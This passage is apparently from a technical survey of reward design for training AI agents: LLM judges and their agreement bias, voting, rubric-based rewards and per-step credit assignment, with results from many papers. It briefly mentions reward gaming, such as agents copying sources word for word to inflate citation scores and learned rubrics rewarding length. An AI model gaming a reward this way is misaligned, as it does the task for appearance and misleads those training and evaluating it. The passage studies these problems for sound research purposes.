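The strictest judge in the test caught 92.2% of failures but accepted only 73.0% of successes. Its overall accuracy was 83.9%, well below that of Claude Opus 4.8. If the agent succeeded 10% of the time, this judge's precision would be 51%, slightly higher than Opus 4.8's, but it would reject more than a quarter of the agent's few successes. At the same success rate, the Universal Verifier's precision would be 88% with the error rates from the set its developers worked on, but only 49% with those from the outside annotators' set.

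An agent that succeeds half the time would make the 90% judge's precision 90%. Judges are therefore least trustworthy early in training, or on the hardest tasks, where a trainer most needs to recognize the occasional success. (How such errors affect the trained agent is the subject of a later section.)

### Agreement bias and writing the standard first

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to approve failed work agreement bias. The paper tested judges on about 1,300 rollouts from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena whose tasks involve images. The judges accepted most successes, but many caught little more than half of the failures, and some caught fewer. Their written reasoning often included excuses for what had gone wrong.

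Language models' tendency to prefer their own writing can't fully explain the bias, which also appeared when judge and agent came from different model families and when the judge saw none of the agent's own text. The bias was worse for weaker judges and for rollouts from stronger agents. It was also worse when judges could choose only success or failure than when they could also choose partial success. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 36% of failures with two categories and 47% with three.

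Their remedy is to have the judge work out what success requires before it sees the attempt. The model first reads only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how a good attempt would go. It then reads the rollout and grades it using that description. For the flight booking, the description might include sorting by price, filtering for direct flights and confirming the date. Having written this down, the judge is less likely to accept the first flight on the page.

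These are the rates over both benchmarks, in per cent, before and after the change:

| Judge | Failures caught | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 → 65 | 96 → 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 → 76 | 94 → 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 → 78 | 90 → 87 |
| GPT-5 | 78 → 87 | 86 → 85 |

The largest gains were 25 points in catching failures and 14 points in accuracy, both for GPT-4.1 mini. On OSWorld, where the agent succeeded 22% of the time, the formula above gives Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning a precision of about 50% before the change and 65% after it.

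Some of the successes that the two-step judge rejects are debatable. Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest item and the agent buys the first search result. If that item happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark's program accepts the purchase, but the two-step judge rejects it because the agent never compared prices. Rejecting it may be better for training, since the same habit would fail on pages where the first result isn't the cheapest.

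Andrade and colleagues also used the judge to supervise an agent while it worked, so that the agent could go back and correct itself. On VisualWebArena, the ordinary judge raised success from 45% to 46%, and the two-step judge raised it to 54%. On OSWorld, the ordinary judge raised success from 22% to 24%, and the two-step judge raised it to 27%. These experiments didn't change the agent's parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about how well the method would work as a training reward.

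### Voting

Judges are also inconsistent. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9% of verdicts. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026), a report from the data company Scale AI, describes a judge that gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If the copies came from a GRPO group of three attempts, their advantages would be $-1.36$, $+0.34$ and $+1.02$, although there is no difference between them to learn from.

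Averaging or voting removes random variation of this kind, but not a tendency to approve that all the verdicts share. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, Andrade and colleagues found that a majority vote raised accuracy from 65% to 67% on VisualWebArena and lowered it from 71% to 69% on OSWorld. On failed VisualWebArena rollouts, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time. If a judge is more likely than not to accept a particular failure, adding more votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

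Combining different judges doesn't help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the best three judges beat the best single judge by about a point, at several times the cost. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well judges check individual criteria in research and coding tasks. Its results are somewhat more favourable, with consistent but diminishing gains from voting.

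A trainer can instead reward a rollout only if every judge passes it. With three independent judges, each right 90% of the time, false passes in the earlier example would fall from 90 to about 1 and true passes from 90 to 73, raising precision from 50% to almost 99%. But if half of the 90 false passes came from rollouts convincing enough to get past every judge, about 45 would remain and precision would be only about 62%. Sun's team observed something closer to the second case.

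To build training data, the researchers had several strong judges score each rollout and kept the roughly 85% on which almost all the judges agreed and the strongest judge did not dissent. They used about 97,000 examples from these rollouts to train an open judge called OS-Shepherd, then used GRPO to improve it on failures that looked like successes. After training, the 9-billion-parameter version caught 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9%, and 57.6% on the hard subset, up from 14.1%. It accepted fewer successes, 86.6% instead of 98.9%.

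The main attraction of a small reward model is its low cost. A modest training run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 rollouts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun's team estimates that these would cost about 2,300 dollars with GPT-5.5 and 68 dollars with the small OS-Shepherd.

However, a judge trained only once may become unreliable, because the agent changes during training and Andrade's results suggest that a stronger agent's failures are harder to catch. Retraining the judge on the agent's latest rollouts would keep its examples current, but each round would require new, reliable labels.

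### Finer scores

Two rollouts often receive the same mark even though one is better. On TerminalBench, Kwok and colleagues found that an ordinary judge tied 27% of the pairs it compared. Their method uses the probabilities behind the mark. If $p(v_g \mid x, \tau)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to mark $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is the value of that mark, the score is the average

$$R(x,\tau) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g \mid x,\tau)\,\phi(v_g).$$

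Suppose a judge gives one rollout a 60% chance of deserving 15 out of 20 and a 40% chance of deserving 16. It gives another a 60% chance of deserving 15 and a 40% chance of deserving 12. An ordinary judge that reports the most likely mark would give both rollouts 15, while weighting each mark by its probability gives averages of 15.4 and 13.8.

Kwok's team measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful rollout above a failed one for the same task. Using the 20 most likely marks instead of only the top one raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria reached 78.3%, while the best single criterion reached 76.4%.

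Finer scores help a trainer choose among attempts. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) also choose among attempts, by turning each rollout into a written account of what the agent did and having a judge compare the accounts. Finer scores are riskier as a training reward, because GRPO can amplify small score differences unrelated to quality. Kwok and colleagues used their scores in GRPO, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned with about 1.1 times the sample efficiency, but the tasks were mathematics problems whose answers a program could check.

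Judges also do poorly at grading degrees of success. When Sun's team had them rate how efficiently a successful agent had worked and how closely its actions had matched the user's intent, the best judge averaged only 63.5% over the possible ratings.

### Judges that gather evidence

Voting and finer scores make better use of the record, but the judge still has to guess at anything missing from it, such as a date. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested a judge that first reads the log to find the important steps, then examines their screenshots and can request more. It matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that inspected the final state of the applications matched them on 113. The program can read a whole file, for example, while a screenshot of a terminal shows only the last few lines.

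An agentic judge closes some of this gap by acting in the environment itself. It might open the finished spreadsheet, run the code or, for a flight, log in to the customer's account and read the booking. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares verifiers ranging from plain judges to such agents, and introduces an open-source verifier called Gandalf. Its test data come from banking tasks and include the agents' rollouts, the files they produced, and human judgments on each criterion. The approach depends on access. A judge that can't log in to the airline's site has no more evidence about the booking than the agent had.

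Even with the right file, a judge may not receive everything in it. For a financial task, Shi and colleagues gave their judge a reference memo known to be correct, and the memo scored 0.5. The software that prepared the file had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge noted that it couldn't verify the chart data but gave credit for those items anyway. After the researchers added a model that could read images, the memo scored 0.98. The new setup also detected a chart in which another model had drawn a loss as a gain, and that document's score fell to 0.35.

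Scale turns every criterion that a program can check into a program and leaves the rest to the judge. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) see a wider move towards combining rewards in this way. But checking programs need testing too. Shi's team used coding models to write 603 of them, and all gave the reference answer full marks. The team then changed the most important number in the finished work for 38 tasks. In 25 cases the score stayed at 100%. In the other 13, a check caught the error but had so little weight in the average that the total fell by at most 10.7%, and none of the 38 corrupted documents failed.

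## Rubrics as rewards

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole rollout has to decide which faults matter. A rubric specifies these in advance as a list of weighted criteria. The judge then answers narrower questions, such as whether a travel plan stays within the budget, and a formula turns the answers into a reward.

### Turning criteria into a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each task $x$ a list of $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$. For an output $\hat{y}$, the judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the normalized weighted sum

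$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. The same formula covers a unit test, which can be treated as a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose the task is to plan a weekend in Chicago. The rubric gives +5 for staying within the budget, +3 for explaining how to get from each place to the next, and −2 for sending the user to a museum on a day when it is closed. A plan stays within the budget, leaves out the directions and avoids the closed museum. Gunjal's team rephrase each fault as something to avoid and make its weight positive, so the plan earns 2 points for the museum:

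$$r = \frac{5\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 1}{5+3+2} = 0.7.$$

Some researchers keep the negative weight and divide by the positive weights only. The same plan then scores $5/8 = 0.625$. If it included the closed museum, it would score $(5-2)/8 = 0.375$, compared with 0.5 under the first formula. Both formulas have the same effect in GRPO training. For any one task, the first score is a fixed multiple of the second plus a constant (here, 0.8 times the second plus 0.2), and these constants cancel when GRPO computes the advantages.

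Getting a sign wrong is more serious. Two of the example criteria from Gunjal's team have a weight of −1, but one describes a fault ("does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast) and the other describes the absence of a fault (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). A formula that treats both criteria alike will reward the fault in one of the two cases.

Rubrics suit GRPO mainly because they give partial credit, so attempts that all fall short can still get different scores. But minor merits can make up for a major failure. A plan that breaks the budget but meets the other two criteria still scores 0.5. Scale's corrupted financial documents, described earlier, had the same problem.

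The trainer can instead show the judge the whole rubric, ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10, and rescale that rating to between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a broken budget as fatal in one plan and a small overrun as forgivable in another, and nobody has to choose numerical weights. But a rating of 4 doesn't show which criteria the plan failed.

Rubrics can also supplement a reward that a program computes. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that penalize unsound reasoning in mathematics even when a solution would get full marks from a check of its final answer.

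### Training on medical and scientific questions

Gunjal's team tested rubric rewards on single answers. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and had GPT-4o or o3-mini use each reference answer to write a rubric for its question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 because correcting the imbalance too quickly is dangerous. A judge without that criterion could easily reward an answer that confidently recommends 780.

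The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps using GRPO, with 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The main baseline used the same judge, which rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations used earlier to test distillation, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

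The overall rating worked best. The weighted sum did less well, and Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. They set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for faults. A fixed list of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) did worse than rubrics written for each question.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may reflect adaptation to this judge. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

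### Experts, reference answers and generated rubrics

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so Gunjal's team could compare them with rubrics written by a model. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. In the last three rows, the judge gave an overall rating using the rubric.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Cloning expert answers | 20.4% |
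| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two scores are too close to rank. The setup in the last row appears to be the same as one that scored 37.2% in another of the paper's comparisons, so rerunning an experiment can change the result by more than the gap between physicians and the model.

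The reference answer made a larger difference. Without references, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, with GPT-4o's rubrics the best. With o3-mini's rubrics, adding references raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%. Turning a reference into criteria also worked better than asking the judge to compare each answer with the reference directly. But this method needs a reference answer, and many agent tasks don't have one.

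The rubric's finer details had modest effects on the score. Using only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%, removing the criteria that describe faults left it unchanged, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the fault criteria made no difference because models are poor at anticipating which mistakes an answer will contain. The inconsistent wording of these criteria could be another reason.

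Rubrics can help a weak judge considerably. Adding rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

Without experts or reference answers, a trainer can still use people's preferences between pairs of answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use such preferences to train a rubric generator and a judge together. Their system is called Rubric-ARM. The generator reads the question and writes criteria. The judge then reads the criteria and two answers, and chooses one. If $o$ is its choice and $o^\star$ the human label, both models learn from the reward

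$$R(o,o^\star)=\mathbb{1}[o=o^\star],$$

which is 1 when the choice matches the label and 0 otherwise. (The judge gets an additional reward for addressing each criterion in the required format.) Because the generator sees only the question, it can't write criteria to suit an answer it already knows to be the winner.

Updating both models at once is unstable, since each keeps changing what the other has to learn. Xu's team therefore alternates between training the judge with the rubrics fixed and training the generator with the judge fixed, starting with the judge. Training the generator first lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because a poor judge can choose the wrong answer even with a good rubric, and the generator is then penalized for the judge's mistake.

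The 74.8% is an average over ten sets of paired answers. An untrained model of the same size, prompted to act as both generator and judge, averaged 58.9%, and a generator and judge trained separately averaged 70.1%. In one example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. One rival judge preferred an answer about armed conflict, and another reached no decision. Rubric-ARM included a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and chose correctly. It was less reliable on matters of taste, scoring 63.2% on pairs of creative texts, where guessing would get about half right.

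Xu and colleagues also used Rubric-ARM as the reward in GRPO. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of instruction-following and general helpfulness from 46.8 to 55.4. The average was 52.3 when RM-R1, another trained judge, supplied the reward. The rubric generator learns whatever criteria best predict the preference labels, so if the labellers tended to favour long answers, it could learn to write criteria that reward length.

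### Adding one criterion at a time

A trainer can add a rubric's criteria gradually. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained story-writing models on single criteria, such as plot coherence. Scores on the chosen criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. For fiction, the method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

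The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and it compares stories in pairs instead of marking them one by one. With $G$ stories in a group, the reward for story $i$ under criterion $m$ is the share of the other stories it beats:

$$R^{(m)}_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y^{(m)}_{i\succ j},$$

where $y^{(m)}_{i\succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers story $i$ to story $j$ and 0 otherwise. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally. In a group of eight, a story that beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion and two of them on each older one scores $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac27\approx 0.57$.

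Comparisons produce different scores even when a judge would give every story the same mark. But as with a preference reward model, the scores are only relative. A group's average reward is always 0.5, whether its stories are good or bad.

Motwani's team trained a 4-billion-parameter model and separated the two parts of the method. For fiction, the table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story to the starting model's. For HealthBench, it shows the reported improvement over the starting model.

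| Method | Fiction | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from using comparisons, while most of the gain in medicine came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues explain that medical criteria, such as listing all the side effects of a treatment, are easier for a judge to score on an absolute scale than literary criteria are. Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons between stories from the trained model and the starting model, and they preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare the trained model's stories with those of the rival methods.

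The best order for the criteria is unclear. Three random orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0% on the same fiction test, at least as high as the chosen order did. On another writing benchmark, their win rates ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%, so either the order matters or the measurements are noisy.

The method also needs many comparisons. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, so a rubric of 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons for one question once every criterion is active. This would take a lot of compute for agents, because the judge might have to read two long records for each comparison. Motwani's team propose training research agents on the early stages of a task first, with criteria for those stages, but they have not tested this.

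### Research agents with changing rubrics

The results so far come from single answers. A research agent searches, reads and searches again before it writes a report, and the report may contain facts that whoever wrote the rubric didn't know. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to do this. It can call tools up to ten times to search the web, open pages and find passages in scientific papers, and it must cite its sources.

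Before training, the system searches the web for each question and gives the results to a model that writes a starting rubric. Those criteria remain in use throughout. During training, GPT-4.1 reads a group of the agent's reports on the same question, together with what the agent found, and writes additional criteria. Some reward useful information that the existing rubric overlooks. Others penalize bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. (Later sections discuss how agents exploit rewards and what trainers can do about it.)

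The system limits the rubric's growth by scoring all the reports on each added criterion and discarding any criterion on which they all get the same score. It keeps the remaining criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviations. This suits GRPO, because a criterion that all eight reports meet adds the same amount to every score and changes no advantage. A criterion that four of the eight meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible. The weakness is that the system also discards any criterion that every report fails, however important it is, unless it is one of the starting criteria.

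The agent first learned by cloning 16,000 rollouts from GPT-5, then by GRPO on about 9,000 open research questions. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each report against the rubric. There were also smaller rewards for correct formatting, searching and good citations. The benchmarks cover scientific literature (ScholarQA), medicine, research questions from many fields and general research:

| Agent | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
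|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after cloning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average by 11.7 points. DR Tulu's small lead over OpenAI's product comes entirely from ScholarQA, which also grades citations. All four benchmarks use rubrics that people wrote or checked, so training on rubrics prepares an agent for this kind of test. An early version of the agent improved less on questions with short, checkable answers, from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its reinforcement learning had included no such questions.

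Changing the rubric during training accounts for only a small part of the gain. It added up to two points over using the starting criteria alone, though the gap was still widening as training went on. Shao and colleagues compared fixed rubrics in runs of 500 steps. The agent started at 54.7 and reached 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, 55.6 with rubrics written from a model's memory and 56.7 with rubrics based on a web search. Those runs used only scientific questions, and nearly all the improvement was on ScholarQA. Even with the search-based rubrics, none of the other three scores rose by more than 0.4 points.

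The method doesn't require a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model the agent was built from, wrote the changing criteria and judged the reports, 1,000 training steps added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models did both. The researchers conclude that the agent was not simply absorbing a stronger model's knowledge through its judgments. That seems fair for the reinforcement learning stage, though cloning GPT-5 had already added 22 points. They also found that a higher reward during training did not always mean a higher benchmark score.

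This kind of training needs many suitable questions and criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) constructs training data that pairs each research task with a rubric for its report.

### Agents that write rubrics for themselves

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) built on DR Tulu and also used rubrics to guide the agent's own work. The agent works in four marked stages: planning, research, review and answering. While planning, it writes a rubric listing what it needs to know, what analysis the answer requires and which mistakes to avoid. After each search, it checks the evidence against the rubric, which it can revise if it learns something unexpected.

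The agent is never scored against its own rubric, because it could then earn a high reward by setting itself easy criteria. Instead, a judge compares several rollouts for the same question and writes separate scoring criteria for each stage, so training can give the stages different amounts of credit (the next section explains how such methods work).

The same model also learns to write advice based on completed rollouts. A judge, which can see the scores and the scoring criteria, estimates how useful each piece of advice would be for future attempts, and GRPO uses that estimate as a reward. The system stores the best advice so that the agent can consult it in later attempts during training. The agent had no access to the stored advice in the main tests.

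The agent averaged 49.2 across HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearchBench and ResearchRubrics after cloning, and 55.5 after reinforcement learning. The second score is higher than the 53.9 averaged by Gemini 3.1 Pro with a search tool, although Gemini is a much larger model and supplied the demonstrations.

DR Tulu averaged 53.6 on the same four benchmarks, 1.9 points behind RubricEM, but this gap doesn't show that RubricEM's reinforcement learning is better. RubricEM led by 3.2 points after cloning, and DR Tulu then gained more from reinforcement learning, 7.6 points compared with 6.3, although it trained for 500 more steps. The agents also learned from different teachers and judges.

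Li and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which every agent started from the same cloned model and trained for 600 steps. Adding either stage-by-stage scoring or the advice training to DR Tulu's method improved the average score, and adding both gave the best result. Each run took about eight days on 16 GPUs. They tested the agents on only 100 questions per benchmark, so small differences could be due to chance.

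RubricEM also improved on short questions, from 67.8% to 73.5% on average. The largest gain was on DeepSearchQA, from 37.0% to 53.0%. As with DR Tulu, the reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long reports, so the agent seems to have become better at searching, not just at writing reports that a judge scores highly.

### Tool use in business software

An office agent may have to find a support ticket, look up its author in another system and calculate a percentage. Scale trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 examples of tasks like this, updating only a small set of added parameters (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, April 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the agent's tool calls and their outputs and marked each rubric criterion as passed or failed. The reward was the share of essential criteria passed, so passing three of five earned 0.6.

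The test was MCP Atlas, a set of tasks in which agents must choose among tools such as databases, calendars and email. A task counts as passed if the agent's score reaches a threshold:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of the criteria | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks passed at a threshold of 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks passed at a threshold of 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

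The pass rates doubled while coverage rose by only 6.9 points. Thresholds can cause this, because a task whose score rises from 0.45 to 0.55 adds little to the average but changes from a failure to a pass. Even at the lower threshold, the trained agent failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

Dumitru and colleagues also report that the trained agent repeated fewer calls, more often used the right parameters on the first attempt, and usually stopped by itself before reaching the step limit. In a sample rollout, an agent correctly finds who first commented on a billing ticket, but then looks for customer feedback with a finance tool, retrieves a company's share prices and reports a wrong percentage. This rollout would receive no reward if only complete success counted, but a rubric can give it credit for the first part.

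The company argues that without partial credit, most training batches would have provided no learning signal. This is plausible for a model that starts with so few successes, but the report includes no run with an all-or-nothing reward. It also says that shortening tool outputs and limiting the number of steps had a significant effect, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. Scale built the training dataset and invites readers to ask about it, so an independent replication would be useful.

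### Combining expert criteria with a retrieval score

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make more use of a small amount of expert time. They work at Vanguard, an investment company, and want to improve searches of financial documents. A model rewrites the user's question as a search query, and a fixed search system retrieves passages. They call the model an agent, but they train only the rewriting step, so the evidence is closer to that from studies of single answers.

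Experts examine about 100 rewritten queries, say whether each one found the answer, and explain why. The researchers turn the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping important names and numbers, being specific and being well formed. They then check the judge's scores against expert labels they had held back, so that a bad rubric can be caught before it misleads the model. The reward combines the resulting rubric score with a retrieval score:

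$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}, \qquad R_{\text{expert}}=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{s_c}{2}.$$

The judge gives each criterion a mark $s_c$ of 0, 1 or 2, the weights $w_c$ add up to 1, and $a$ sets the balance between the two parts. A program computes the retrieval score from the positions of passages that contain the answer, and lowers it if the query loses important words or is badly formed. Before any such reduction, a query scores 0.47 if only the first retrieved passage contains the answer, and 0.23 if only the third does. A check for an answer among the top three passages would give both queries a score of 1.

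With groups of eight, the combined reward produced different scores within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward. Bansal and colleagues report gains of up to 6% in finding the answer among the top three passages and up to 6.7% in a measure of how highly it ranked.

They justify the method by noting that there is no signal when every attempt fails, but found that this happened in only 18.3% of groups. If the two figures come from the same run, every query must have succeeded in about 75% of groups. The finer scores would then have helped mostly by distinguishing good queries from better ones.

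The experiment used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions, not financial documents. The paper describes the method as needing no correct answer for each query, but the retrieval score depends on whether the retrieved passages contain that answer. For a firm's own documents, where nobody has recorded the answers, the trainer would have to rely on the expert rubric or find another way to score retrieval.

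## Long rollouts and credit for single steps

The rubric methods described so far mostly give one score when the agent finishes, and GRPO then gives every action in the rollout the same advantage. If a booking fails because the agent picked the wrong month, training makes that mistake less likely, but also the correct route, correct passenger name and sensible choice of fare in the same rollout.

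### What length does to training

Over many rollouts these errors mostly cancel out, because successful bookings also contain the correct name, but this takes a lot of data. If one action in 50 determines the result, the policy gradient adds 49 terms of noise to the one term that matters. The variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, so a 50-step task needs about ten times as many rollouts as a 5-step task for an equally reliable update.

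Success also becomes rarer. With the 2% error rate from the earlier booking example, an agent that can't undo its mistakes completes only about 1% of 228-step tasks. At a 1% success rate, the probability that a group of eight rollouts contains any success is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077.$$

With a right-or-wrong reward, the agent therefore learns nothing from about 92% of groups. The trainer needs about 13 groups, or 104 rollouts, to get one it can learn from. Training then strongly reinforces every action in that group's single successful rollout, including any detours.

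Each rollout is also slow to produce. A single attempt at a household task in ALFWorld can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, according to *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

### Tasks that an agent can repeat

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. In a grindable task, many copies of an agent can make attempts in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can restart from the same point. Programming tasks meet this condition, since a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the code. Amazon, however, would detect and block that many agents practising the same checkout on its site. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why agents have improved more slowly at using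 computers than at coding.

Repeating a task helps with credit assignment because a trainer can change one action and see whether the result changes. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election this way to find out which decision won it.

Patel's comparison between fields is suggestive, but the fields differ in other ways. He mentions that models get less good visual data before this training and that an hour of video takes about a million tokens. He also calls computer use clearly verifiable, but that is true only for someone who can see the result, and someone training an agent on a live site usually can't. A copy of the site makes the task both repeatable and checkable, so an agent's progress on copied sites wouldn't show whether it had been held back by too little repetition or by results that couldn't be checked.

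Such copies take a lot of work to build, though developers seem willing to pay for practice environments. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in the following year.

### Getting more out of the final score

Trainers can assign credit more precisely without adding a judge. The simplest change is to treat each turn as a separate action. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments, calculate the return from each turn onwards and compare it with all the other turns in the batch:

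$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \frac{G_t - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount for later rewards. If the only reward is 1 for a completed booking and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action of a five-turn booking has a return of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. In a ten-turn booking its return is 0.39, so discounting favours finishing quickly, which GRPO with one score per rollout does not. Liu's team tested the effect of $\gamma$ with a game in which the agent guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns whether the answer is higher or lower. With smaller values of $\gamma$, the agent moved towards binary search, the best strategy, which needs about $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ guesses.

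Across eight environments, Liu and colleagues found that their method matched or beat GRPO, with the largest difference in the guessing game and Sudoku, where each turn receives its own reward. When the only reward comes at the end, discounting gives more credit to later actions, whether or not they mattered. Comparing turns across the whole batch also mixes tasks of different difficulty, so a clumsy success at an easy task can get a positive advantage because other tasks were harder.

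Feng's team avoid that problem by comparing actions taken from the same state. Their method, GiGPO, looks through a group of rollouts for states that occur more than once and collects the actions that followed. It then adds two advantages together:

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega\, A^S(a_t).$$

$A^E$ is the usual advantage of the whole rollout. $A^S$ compares the discounted return after action $a_t$ with the returns after other actions from the same state, and $\omega$ is the weight on $A^S$.

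In the paper's example, two shoppers reach the same page of search results. One clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. The other clicks "Next Page" and never finds the product. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the purchase comes one step after the right click, the three actions from the results page have these returns:

| Action | Return | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
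| Right item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Wrong item, later corrected | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Next page | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The order is sensible, although the wrong click still gets a positive score because the agent recovered from it.

GiGPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.1% on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 12.6 and 9.1 points. These are averages over three training runs. The extra calculations took about half a second in an iteration of roughly six minutes. (The paper puts this at under 0.002% of the time, but its own timings imply about 0.15%, which is still negligible.)

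GiGPO depends on states that recur. In ALFWorld over 65% of them did, partly because untrained agents get stuck in loops. A live airline page with changing prices and adverts might never appear twice in the same form. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version that groups states by meaning instead. But two payment pages may look alike when one agent has already entered the wrong date, and GiGPO would then raise or lower the score for clicking "Pay" because of that earlier mistake. If all eight attempts fail with no reward along the way, every return is zero and comparing states can't help.

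### Learning what a state is worth

A learned value function can compare situations that never repeat exactly. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train one model to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking turn $a$ in state $s$, and another to estimate $V(s)$, the expected return before the agent chooses. Training pushes the two estimates towards

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \approx \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)],$$

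where $s'$ is the next state. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the turn's advantage, and a policy gradient then trains the tokens within the turn.

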